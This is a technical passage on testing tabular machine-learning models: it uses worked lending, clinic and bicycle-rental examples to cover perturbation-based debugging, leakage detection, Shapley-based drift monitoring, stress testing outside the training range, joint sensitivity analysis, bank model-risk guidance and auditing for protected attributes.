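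Suppose the lender trains a new model on four features, with income in thousands:

risk = 0.30 − 0.001 × income − 0.02 × missed payments + 0.05 if the application number is below 5,000 + 0.50 if the lender has made any collection calls.

The engineer can run the model but can't see this formula. The test starts from an applicant with an income of 50, one missed payment, application number 7,200 and no collection calls. The model predicts 0.23 for this applicant.

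| Feature | Expected effect on risk | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Falls slightly as income rises | 50 to 60 | 0.22 |
| Missed payments | Rises | 1 to 2 | 0.21 |
| Application number | None | 7,200 to 3,000 | 0.28 |
| Collection calls | Rises moderately | 0 to 1 | 0.73 |

Only income affects the prediction as expected. Missed payments move it in the wrong direction, and the engineer discovers that another team had changed the column to count payments made on time. The application number should be irrelevant, but it affects the prediction because numbers below 5,000 came from an old branch that had kept mostly the files of borrowers who defaulted.

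The collection calls are a case of leakage, in which the training data contain information about the answer that nobody has when the model makes its prediction. The lender calls borrowers only after they default, so a call almost gives away the outcome. The model looks accurate on past records but does worse on new applicants, who have never had a call. Permutation importance on test data wouldn't reveal the fault, because the test data contain the same leak and the feature would look very useful. The size of the effect is the first clue, and the engineer can confirm the leak by checking when the lender recorded each value.

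A departure from the list isn't always a fault. In Chen and colleagues' mortality model, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. That could come from a coding error, the way the model divided an effect among dependent features, or a real pattern among the people surveyed. If the engineer finds the same pattern in training records known to be correct, the expectation may need changing.

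The last step covers every feature because a repair can move a fault to another feature. If the lender deletes the column of collection calls, the retrained model may get the same information from another column, such as the current status of the account.

### Two features that always agree

An engineer can't find some faults with realistic records. Suppose the lender stores each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from the employer's payroll, and the two figures agree in every training record. Training might produce any of four models, which all use the formula 0.30 − 0.002 × income but each define "income" differently. For an applicant with 60 in both columns, all four predict 0.18. The engineer then changes one column at a time.

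| Income used by the model | Form raised to 80 | Payroll raised to 80 | Form lowered to 40 | Payroll lowered to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Payroll | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average of the two | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Higher of the two | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The four models return the same prediction whenever the two columns agree. Anything the engineer calculates from such records alone, including accuracy and conditional Shapley values, must therefore be the same for all four.

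Whether the model uses income from the form or the payroll matters because applicants can write any figure on the form. Overstating income by 20,000 lowers the predicted risk from 0.18 to 0.14 if the model uses the form, but has no effect if it uses the payroll. An applicant who does this submits a real record of the kind that looked unrealistic in training.

The engineer also needs to try both higher and lower values. Lowering either column alone doesn't change the output of the model that uses the higher income, so an engineer who tried only lower values would conclude that the model uses neither.

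### Features that the model uses but shouldn't

In a simulation, Molnar and colleagues drew 20 features and the target independently, so the best possible model would have predicted the average target for every record. Marginal Shapley values showed which features the overfitted model used, but permutation importance on test data indicated that all 20 were irrelevant.

A short calculation shows why shuffling didn't raise the error. Because the target is independent of the features, the expected squared error on new data is

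E[(Y − f(X))²] = Var(Y) + E[(f(X) − E[Y])²].

If the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its variance is about 0.083. Suppose the overfitted predictions have a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from the average target. This adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, for a total of 0.093. Shuffling a feature doesn't change the distribution of the records, so overfitting still adds 0.01 and the expected error stays at 0.093.

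Using both measures helps an engineer find faults. A feature with large Shapley values but no permutation importance changes the predictions without improving them, which suggests overfitting. Permutation importance on the *training* data can support that diagnosis, because shuffling the feature there breaks the accidental patterns the model has memorised and raises the error. Once the overfitting is fixed, the Shapley values of the irrelevant features should be close to zero.

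### Finding faults after deployment

A model that passes these tests can still fail later if the data reaching it change. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Scott Lundberg and colleagues used Shapley values to look for such faults in a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features over four years. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its use during the other three.

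They divided the model's error on each procedure among the features, rather than dividing each prediction. A feature's value is negative if it reduced the error and positive if it increased the error. They plotted these values over time for individual features.

Partway through the simulated deployment, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a bug in the software that prepares the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed when it began. Such a fault is easy to miss in an average. In a hospital with 40 equally busy rooms, swapping two labels would affect 5% of procedures. If the error on those procedures rose by 10%, the overall error would rise by only 0.5%.

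Because the researchers had planted this fault, they knew which of the 2,185 features to look at. They also found faults they had not planted, which are better evidence that the method works. One was a period in which the anaesthesia field was blank, and another was a gradual change in how well atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, worked as a predictor. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), an account from the researchers' own department, the Allen School at the University of Washington, confirms that they found both the deliberate problem and previously undiscovered ones.

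This kind of monitoring requires the actual outcomes. A hospital knows how long a procedure took on the same day, but a lender may wait years to find out who defaults. For such cases, Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes checking whether the attributions of the predictions have changed:

1. Calculate the Shapley values for validation records that resemble the training data.
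2. Calculate them for the new records.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of Shapley values apart.
4. Measure its AUC on records it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that it can't distinguish them.
5. If it can, find out which features' Shapley values it relies on.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues ran a simple test of the idea in *Explanation Shift* (2023). They trained a model to predict the product of two independent standard normal features. In the new data, each feature kept the same distribution, but the two features had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 records in each set, tests on the individual features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their Shapley values did, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁵³ and 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

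The comparison is less impressive than the p-values make it look, because simpler checks would also have found the change. A correlation of 0.2 is easy to detect in 50,000 records. The average product also rises from 0 to 0.2, so a test on the predictions would have worked.

Checking only the predictions can miss changes in the inputs. In another example, the model adds two features. The first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and then the ranges swap. The predictions keep the same distribution, but the Shapley values of the first feature rise and those of the second fall. Comparing Shapley values also avoids alarms about changes in a feature that the model ignores, provided its Shapley values stay at zero.

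That last advantage depends on the choice between marginal and conditional values. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value doesn't depend on the other features, so a change in correlation alone leaves the distribution of each feature's marginal values unchanged. Conditional values can respond to the change, and Mougan Navarro uses them in a linear example of this kind. But they can also give credit to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one, so a change in the unused feature can trigger an alarm. An engineer checking the code would prefer marginal values and test the correlations separately.

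Neither version can measure accuracy without outcomes. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible in general to predict from unlabelled data how much a model has deteriorated, and they present their method as a source of hints for the engineer.

### Removing features at Pinterest

Engineers also vary inputs to find features that a model can do without. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for its recommendation models. The system either shuffles a feature among records or replaces it with an empty value, then measures how the model's accuracy changes. It runs many tests in one pass through the data. On 3 million records, each additional test takes 41 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a separate run, so Pinterest can repeat them daily.

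They normally shuffle each feature only once. The usual advice is to repeat the shuffle, but they have far more records than most analysts. With 150,000 records, the ranking from one shuffle had a median correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the average of nine others. For the same amount of computation, one shuffle of 150,000 records also agreed better with a larger reference test than ten shuffles of 15,000 did. These results support using a single shuffle to rank features, but not to estimate the exact importance of any one feature.

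Testing features one at a time was not enough to decide which to remove. Arun and colleagues took 189 groups of features that could each be shuffled alone without reducing the model's accuracy at predicting whether a user would open an image for a closer look. They then shuffled these groups together, adding one group at a time. Of the 176 additions that changed the accuracy, 68 reduced it. This can happen when features are correlated, because shuffling one leaves its information available in another.

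The answer also differed between predictions. Shuffling all 189 groups improved the AUC for closer looks by about 3.1%, but it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy, by about 3.8% for clicks. An engineer who checked only the predictions of closer looks might have removed features that helped predict clicks.

Pinterest therefore retrains the model without the candidate features and then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. One model, which scores how well an image matches a search, had 111 features. The engineers prepared three versions, with 32, 48 and 59 features removed. All three passed the grouped tests and looked as good as the original after retraining. But in the A/B test, the version with 59 features removed made a secondary measure worse, so Pinterest chose to remove 48.

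The engineers removed eight features from another model, which ranks images. A three-week A/B test found no statistically significant decline in closer looks, clicks or saves. The new version had 29.9% fewer trainable parameters and handled 19.8% to 25.5% more requests in the same time. Together, these changes cut annual infrastructure costs by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The same scores help the engineers check whether a change to a model had its intended effect. In one case, they added a connection to the ranking model to make it rely less on users' past behaviour and more on the content of the images. Removing the signal from the content and quality features then reduced accuracy more in the new model than in the old one.

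### Faults that a clean test can miss

If every feature behaves as expected, the engineer knows how the model responds to the changes tested, but other changes may still reveal a fault. The lender's engineer would have missed the effect of the application number if they had tried only values above 5,000. Testing features separately would also miss a fault that appears only when two of them change together, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

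The predictions can be wrong even if every curve has the right shape. If the lender's staff had recorded only a random half of all defaults, the model would predict about half the true risk. Missed payments would still raise the prediction, income would still lower it and the application number would still have no effect. To find this fault, someone would have to compare the predictions with a complete record of defaults.

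Stable attributions don't guarantee that a model remains accurate either. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained a random forest on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, and then distorted the age and race columns. They compared the false positive rate, which is the share of people flagged among those who should not have been, before and after the change.

| Group | False positive rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
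|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in each group, but the false positive rate rose by 33 points in the protected group and 26 in the other. Age was not among the five features with the largest Shapley values before or after the change, so an engineer watching that list would not have seen a problem with age. Shapley values of predictions don't use the outcomes, so they can't show how many people the model wrongly flagged. Zafar and colleagues also see this as a limit of what the method measures, not a failure of the model.

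Their evidence doesn't rule out all monitoring based on attributions. They compared only which features ranked highest and in what order, whereas Mougan Navarro compares whole distributions of Shapley values and might detect changes that leave the order intact. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several checks, and their combined system raised an alarm in all 22 of their main test cases. But the data had changed in every case, even though the model's performance hardly moved in some of them. They acknowledge they still need to test how often the system would raise false alarms.

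## Stress testing outside the training data

A lender can fix every fault its engineers find in a model and still receive an application unlike any in the training data. A tester runs a stress test to find out what the model will do with such an input. The tester wants the model to extrapolate, because the lender would act on that prediction.

### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

Some unfamiliar inputs come from faults in the software that assembles the records. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe several, using the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. A field may arrive empty, so the software fills in a default. The lookup of a subscriber's listening history in another table may fail, which puts a zero in every activity column. A daily update may not run,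 so the model keeps receiving last week's figures. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a similar list to test systems that look for anomalies in tables. Its list includes random noise, swapped categories and columns multiplied by a constant, which has the same effect as sending them in the wrong units.

Other unfamiliar inputs are accurate but reflect conditions that have changed since the training data was collected. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warned that banks use models outside the models' original setting, deliberately when they enter new markets and inadvertently when the economy or their customers change. In a recession, for example, incomes may fall and missed payments rise to levels the lender has never recorded.

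The same record can call for different predictions depending on why the activity is zero. A subscriber who has stopped listening is more likely to cancel, but a failed lookup does not change a subscriber's risk. The model receives the same zeros in both cases and returns the same prediction, so it cannot be right about both groups unless it also receives an input indicating that the lookup failed.

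Leest and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong cause for a change in the data. They used two methods to estimate a cancellation model's F1 score on new data without the new outcomes. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that were right with the share of actual cancellations that the model found.) Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

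| What changed | Assuming the score stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More subscribers with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Lookup failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method.

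When the cause is a data fault, the tester can measure its effect on the model's error directly. Deleting an applicant's income from a record doesn't change whether they repaid the loan, so the tester can take old records with known outcomes, introduce the same fault and compare the model's error before and after. Leest and colleagues build on this method by also reweighting the old records to match the current population. In their experiments, which included data on loan defaults, accounting for both the fault and the change in population generally improved the estimates. But they inserted the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified them, and identifying faults is often the hard part in a live system.

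Damaging records at random may make a model look safer than it is, because real errors tend to follow patterns. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,100 columns with gaps in 398 public census tables. For 91% of these columns, they could use the other columns to predict which entries were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. This may overstate the pattern, because always guessing "missing" in a column that is 90% empty would score 0.95. Their system, SAVAGE, searches for the realistic pattern of errors that does the most harm. Corrupting about 5% of the data with such patterns did far more damage than random errors. SAVAGE tests the whole process of building a model, including training, so this result does not show how much the same errors would harm a finished model.

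A blank record is an easy extreme case to test. *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports such a test on the Colon dataset, which has 40 records in one class and 22 in the other. The model classified 98.39% of the full records correctly, but only 64.52% when every value was zero or an overall average. Since 64.52% is 40 out of 62, the model probably assigned every blank record to the larger class. A lender would want to know whether its model scores blank applications and whether it approves them.

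### A height sent in inches

Suppose a clinic's model predicts an adult's weight from height and was trained on people between 150 and 190 cm tall. A new device sends heights in inches, so the model receives 67 for a person who is 170 cm tall. We can compare four models that all predict 52 kg at 150 cm, 70 kg at 170 cm and 88 kg at 190 cm.

| Model | Prediction for a height of 67 | Behaviour outside the data |
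|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −22.7 kg | Continues the line |
| ReLU neural network | 2.2 kg | Continues its last straight piece |
| Random forest | 52 kg | Stays flat |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 70 kg | Returns to a constant |

The linear regression predicts weight as 0.9 × height − 83, which gives −22.7 at a height of 67. The random forest's prediction is constant below its lowest threshold, so it predicts the same weight at 67 as at 150.

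A *support vector machine* with a radial kernel predicts

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−γ(x − xᵢ)²),

where the sum runs over training records, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each record's influence shrinks rapidly with distance. If γ is 0.01, the exponential is 0.78 for a training height 5 cm away and about 10⁻³⁰ for one 83 cm away. At 67, nothing is left except b, which is 70 in this example.

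A *ReLU network* is built from units that return the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Its output therefore consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. If the lowest piece has a slope of 0.6 kg per centimetre and there are no kinks below 150 cm, the prediction is 52 − 0.6 × 83 = 2.2 kg. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. This works well if the true relationship is also straight, but a network that learned x² between −3 and 3 and continued with a slope of 6 would predict 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

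The theorem applies only to ReLU networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The network diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens towards zero in the other.

The negative weight is the least dangerous prediction in the table, because someone will notice it. A prediction of 52 kg looks normal, and 70 kg happens to be correct for this person. If the device sends everyone's height in inches, the values will fall between 59 and 75, and the forest will predict 52 kg for every patient and the support vector machine 70 kg. A test on one record could miss this error, but a test on a hundred patients with known weights would reveal it. The simplest protection is to reject any height below 100 before it reaches the model.

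The behavior of some newer models outside the training data is harder to predict from their type. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables. It reads a user's table as examples and predicts outcomes for new rows. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that version 2's forecasts stayed within or close to the range of outcomes in the examples. The paper attributes this to the training, in which the rows to predict usually had outcomes within the range of the examples.

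Version 2.5 behaved differently in *TabularMath* (2026), which turned school maths problems into tables and tested models on answers beyond the training range. Its predictions rose with the correct answers, with a median R² of 0.76. A perfect R² is 1, and always guessing the largest training answer scored −1.67. But version 2.5 gave the right answer only 7.8% of the time, and it got no answers right in 70 of the 100 groups of problems. Tree ensembles were right at most 0.2% of the time. The two papers used different tasks, so their results do not prove that the new version extrapolates better, but they are a good reason to repeat a stress test after an upgrade.

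### Bicycle rentals on a hot winter day

Models can also differ within the range of the data. In *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, Molnar varies the temperature in four models that predict daily bicycle rentals. The linear model's curve is a straight line, and the decision tree's has a single jump. The curves of the random forest and the support vector machine rise smoothly and flatten at high temperatures, and then the support vector machine's curve falls slightly. The fall could mean that people cycle less in great heat, or it could come from the kernel where the data include few hot days, but we can't tell which from the curve alone.

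Molnar warns against reading too much into the far end of such a curve, because raising the temperature to 30 °C while leaving the season as winter describes a quite unrealistic day. This advice suits someone studying the demand for bicycles, but a stress tester may still need that prediction. If someone switches the weather feed to Fahrenheit, a winter day at −1 °C will reach the model as 30, the same input as a winter day at 30 °C.

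A linear model that adds 100 rentals per degree would then forecast 3,100 too many. The decision tree's error could not exceed its one jump. A check on temperature alone would accept the reading, because 30 is normal in summer, so the operator would need a separate limit for each season.

### Judging a prediction without a label

When an input represents a new population or an economic shock, nobody knows the correct prediction yet. The tester can still check whether the predictions follow certain rules, and should write down those rules and their tolerances before running the model. Four kinds of rule are useful.

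| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Every prediction lies between the stated limits | Any prediction lies outside them |
| Required direction | No step moves the prediction the wrong way by more than the tolerance | Any step does |
| Required invariance | An irrelevant change moves the prediction by no more than the tolerance | Any such change moves it further |
| Agreement with a simpler model | The gap between the models is no larger than the limit | The gap is larger |

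*Permitted range.* The lender's formula fails this check because it gives a 70-year-old a negative probability. The lender could make it pass by replacing negative results with zero, but the formula would be no better at telling older applicants apart.

The clinic might require that predicted weight never fall as height rises. For a person who is 210 cm tall, the linear model predicts 106 kg, and the forest predicts 88 kg, the same as it does at 190 cm. The support vector machine fails because its prediction has fallen back almost to 70 kg. The forest passes because its prediction stays flat instead of falling. If the clinic wants taller people to receive higher predictions, the rule must state a minimum rise.

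*Required invariance.* The lender's four-feature model fails this test at any tolerance below 0.05, because its prediction moved by that much when the application number changed. If the clinic's system accepts a unit with each height, it should return the same weight for 170 cm and 66.9 inches, within a tolerance of 0.1 kg to allow for rounding. This tests both the model and the software around it.

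*Agreement with a simpler model.* The tester can fit a simple model, such as a linear regression with a few features, and measure how much its predictions differ from the original model's on ordinary records that neither used in training. The 99th percentile of those gaps is a reasonable limit. If the gap on a stress record is larger, the original model fails the test and should not score such records until someone has investigated. The failure does not show which model is wrong. The 2011 guidance also warned that a close match can give a false sense of comfort. Two random forests would agree on 52 kg for the height in inches, so the simpler model should come from a different family.

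These checks can reveal that a model is bad, but a bad model can still pass them. For example, one that predicted 70 kg for everyone would pass the range, direction and invariance checks.

### Changing several inputs together

So far, each test has changed one input, which can miss faults that appear only in combination. Take f = x₁ · x₂, starting from (0, 0). Raising x₁ to 1 leaves the output at 0, and so does raising x₂ to 1. Raising both gives 1. The interaction between two changes is

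f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

which is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 here.

The same problem arises in the variant of the lender's formula where long employment lowers the predicted risk only from age 40. The 35-year-old with 8 years of employment has a predicted risk of 0.225. Raising only the years of employment to 12 doesn't change the risk, and raising only the age to 45 lowers it by 0.05. Making both changes lowers it by 0.15, three times the sum of the separate effects.

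Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. Imagine that each input ranges from 0 to 1, so that all possible combinations form a cube, and start at its centre. Moving one input as far as it will go reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. All the tested points therefore lie inside or on the largest ball that fits in the cube. With *p* inputs, the ball fills this share of the cube:

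π^(p/2) / [Γ(p/2 + 1) · 2ᵖ],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and only 0.25% for ten. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, conclude that such a test leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. They add that the true coverage is even smaller, because the tested points form a cross inside the ball.

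The argument shows that single changes stay close to the starting point. In ten dimensions, a corner of the cube is 1.58 units from the centre, while a single change moves at most 0.5. But the 99.75% does not measure how many faults the test would miss. Any finite set of points has zero volume, so even a good test covers none of the cube by volume. Single changes are also enough if the model is additive, like the lender's original formula.

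Some corners of the cube also represent people who can't exist, such as the 25-year-old with 35 years of employment. Stress testers still can't ignore the corners, because a shock or a failed lookup can change many inputs at once. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a plain-language account of Saltelli's work, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of inputs.

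People still change one input at a time for understandable reasons. Saltelli and colleagues note that the results are easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. Modellers also trust their starting point, and a model is more likely to crash when several inputs change together. But a crash is useful to a stress tester, and Saltelli and colleagues say that varying all the inputs together usually reveals errors in the model.

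Several designs change inputs together. The numbers of model calls below are for one record or one set of ranges, with ten features.

| Design | Procedure | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Test the starting record, each single change and each pair of changes | 56 |
| Full factorial | Give every feature a low and a high value, and test all combinations | 1,024 |
| Repeated single changes | Change each feature once from each of 20 random starting points | 220 |
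| Random sampling | Draw all ten features at once, many times | Chosen by the tester |
| Scenario | Change several features by amounts that belong together | 1 per scenario |

The *pairs* design needs relatively few tests but can miss effects that appear only when three inputs change together. The *full factorial* design finds these effects, but it doubles in size with each new feature and tests only two values of each. *Repeated single changes* from different starting points are still easy to interpret. If an input's effect differs between starting points, the effect is curved or depends on another input. Saltelli and colleagues count such methods, including the Morris method, as global because they cover many parts of the input space. Drawing ceteris paribus curves for many different applicants has a similar advantage over drawing them for one average applicant.

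With *random sampling*, the tester can calculate how much of the output's variance comes from each input. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y),

the share of the variance we would expect to remove by learning xᵢ. This index can miss interactions too. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, then E[x₁x₂ | x₁] is 0 for every value of x₁, so both inputs have an index of 0. The total-effect index, E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y), measures the variance that remains when we know every input except xᵢ. It is 1 for both inputs, which correctly shows that the output depends on each of them. A tester who reports only first-order indices could therefore conclude that neither input matters.

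A *scenario* suits an economic shock because the shock changes several features together. For a recession, the lender might cut every applicant's income by 20%, add two missed payments and reduce property values by 15%. It could then count how many applicants cross the threshold for refusal. The tester should also combine shocks with data faults. Leest and colleagues point out that the same failed lookup may be harmless in one population and damaging in another.

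### What bank supervisors ask

For 15 years, American bank supervisors explicitly recommended many of these tests. Their 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, asked banks to check that small changes in inputs moved the outputs by an expected amount. It recommended varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and testing extreme values to find the range of inputs for which a model works and when it becomes unstable or inaccurate. It also asked banks to repeat such checks after deployment and watch for inputs approaching those limits.

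On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

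Under the new text, testing may include trying a model on data from outside the training sample or from another period, comparing alternative assumptions and examining the quality of the inputs. The text does not mention sensitivity analysis or stress testing by name. How rigorous the tests should be depends on the model's complexity and importance. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

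The guidance covers AI models such as a random forest that scores loan applications, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

A bank can therefore no longer cite current US guidance as specifically recommending tests with extreme values or joint changes. The 2011 text is still a good basis for a test plan, partly because it recommended that managers decide in advance how they would use the results. If a test showed a model was unreliable for some inputs, they could change the model, rely on it less, restrict its use or develop a new approach. The lender, for example, could send every applicant over 60 to a human underwriter until it had enough records of older borrowers to retrain the model.

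## Auditing for the use of a protected attribute

A lender that has debugged and stress tested its model may still have to show that applicants' sex does not affect their scores. Sex and race are examples of *protected attributes*, characteristics that a decision should not depend on. An auditor can check for this by changing only the protected attribute in each record and seeing whether the prediction changes.

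### The paired test

1. Draw a random sample of the people the model will score.
2. Make two copies of each record, one with sex entered as male and one as female, and leave every other entry alone.
3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the score of the female copy from that of the male copy.
4. Average the differences and calculate an interval for the average.
5. Apply the lender's cut-off to both copies and count the decisions that flip in each direction.

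With *n* pairs, an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of *s*, an approximate 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.20, and the auditor tests 400 applicants. For 100 of them, the predicted risk is 0.04 higher when the applicant is recorded as male rather than female. For the other 300, it doesn't change. The average difference is 0.01, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.012. If 12 applicants would be approved as women but refused as men, 3% of the decisions flip.

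Pairing makes the estimate precise because everything else about the applicant cancels out. If the auditor compared 400 men with 400 different women, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would be about eight times as large.

Some decisions may flip even when the average difference is zero, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If every applicant is far from the cut-off, no decisions may flip even when the average difference is large.

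Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that when auditors divide people by race, gender and age together, the groups shrink and standard fairness measures often flag differences that are only noise. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and gives the smallest disparity detectable in the data. Flip tests on small groups are also uncertain. If an auditor tests eight people from a small group and no decision flips, the share of the group whose decisions would flip could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

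If a model gives different outputs for two copies of a record that differ only in the sex entry, it must be using that entry directly, even if the copies are unrealistic. Identical outputs are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the auditor can't test every combination of inputs. If sex is not among the model's inputs, the auditor can rule out direct use without a test.

### What the test misses

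Suppose a model does not take sex as an input. It gives a score of 0.5 to people with a certain characteristic and 0 to everyone else. The characteristic is present in 80% of men and 20% of women. Changing only a person's sex does not change their score, but men's average score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and women's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, a gap of 0.30.

The characteristic is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The paired test cannot detect its effect because the test holds the proxy fixed.

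The law in many places also covers such effects. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, quote a European Union directive on indirect discrimination, which covers practices that put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. US civil rights law likewise allows practices that have a "substantial legitimate justification". An auditor therefore has to find out how large the gap is, what the proxy is and why the model uses it.

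Removing the protected attribute before training may hardly change the gap between groups in a model's predictions. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick trained four kinds of model on US census data to predict who had a high income, each once with gender as an input and once without. The table gives the rate at which each model classified women as high earners, divided by the rate for men.

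| Model | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Support vector machine | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Decision tree | 0.302 | 0.377 |
| Random forest | 0.315 | 0.302 |

(The paper also labels these figures "group disparity", which it defines as a difference between the rates. But a difference of 0.286 would be too large for the correlation of 0.218 that it reports between gender and the first model's output, so they must be ratios.)

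When gender was left out, the ratio rose for two models and fell for the other two. It stayed well below 0.8, the minimum under a US rule of thumb for hiring. A paired test would have shown that only the models given gender used it directly, although the gap between the sexes was about as wide in the models without it.

### Giving credit to an attribute the model does not use

A conditional Shapley value can reveal the proxy. Suppose the population has equal numbers of men and women, so the average score is 0.25. If we first learn that someone is a man, our best guess of his score rises by 0.15, to 0.40. If we already know whether he has the characteristic, learning his sex doesn't change our guess. The average change over the two orders is 0.075, so the conditional Shapley value of sex is 0.075 for every man and −0.075 for every woman. The marginal Shapley value of sex is zero for both sexes.

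Conditional SHAP values can give credit to sex even when the model does not take it as an input. In debugging, this is a fault, because an engineer might look for a use of sex that isn't in the program. Chen and colleagues suggested that an auditor may find it useful, because it shows that the scores depend on something related to sex. Loftus and colleagues state that SHAP always shows no effect for an attribute the model does not take as an input, but this is true only of marginal values.

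Even so, conditional credit adds little to a simpler check. The change of 0.15 is the difference between men's average score and the overall average. An auditor who knows each person's sex can compare the two groups' averages and find the full gap of 0.30, whereas the conditional credits for men and women differ by only 0.15.

### Predicting sex from the explanations

Comparing averages fails when the effects of several proxies cancel out. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to a person's score for each of two characteristics. The first belongs to 80% of men and 20% of women, and the second to 20% of men and 80% of women. If the two characteristics are independent within each sex, men and women have exactly the same distribution of scores, but men's points usually come from the first characteristic and women's from the second.

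Ferrara's thesis includes a test for such cases, the Equal Treatment Inspector:

1. Calculate the Shapley values of the model's prediction for each person.
2. Train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from those values alone.
3. Check whether it does better than chance.

In the example with two characteristics, the best possible classifier would identify a person's sex 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it used only the scores. The test resembles the monitoring method that compares the explanations of old and new records, except that it compares groups of people.

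The choice between marginal and conditional values can determine the result. Suppose a hiring model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a driving licence and 0 to the rest. Half the applicants are men, and half of each sex has a licence. The model ignores the number of training courses listed in each applicant's file. Every licence holder has taken one course, and every man has taken another that no woman has taken.

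| Applicant | Courses | Marginal: licence | Marginal: courses | Conditional: licence | Conditional: courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no licence | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Man, no licence | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Woman with licence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Man with licence | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A classifier can't predict sex from the marginal values, because they are the same for men and women. The conditional values differ in all four rows, so a classifier could use them to identify everyone's sex without error. But this model uses only the licence, which is equally common in both groups. A test based on conditional values would flag the model entirely because of the column it ignores. Marginal values suit this test better because it is meant to examine how the model reaches its decisions.

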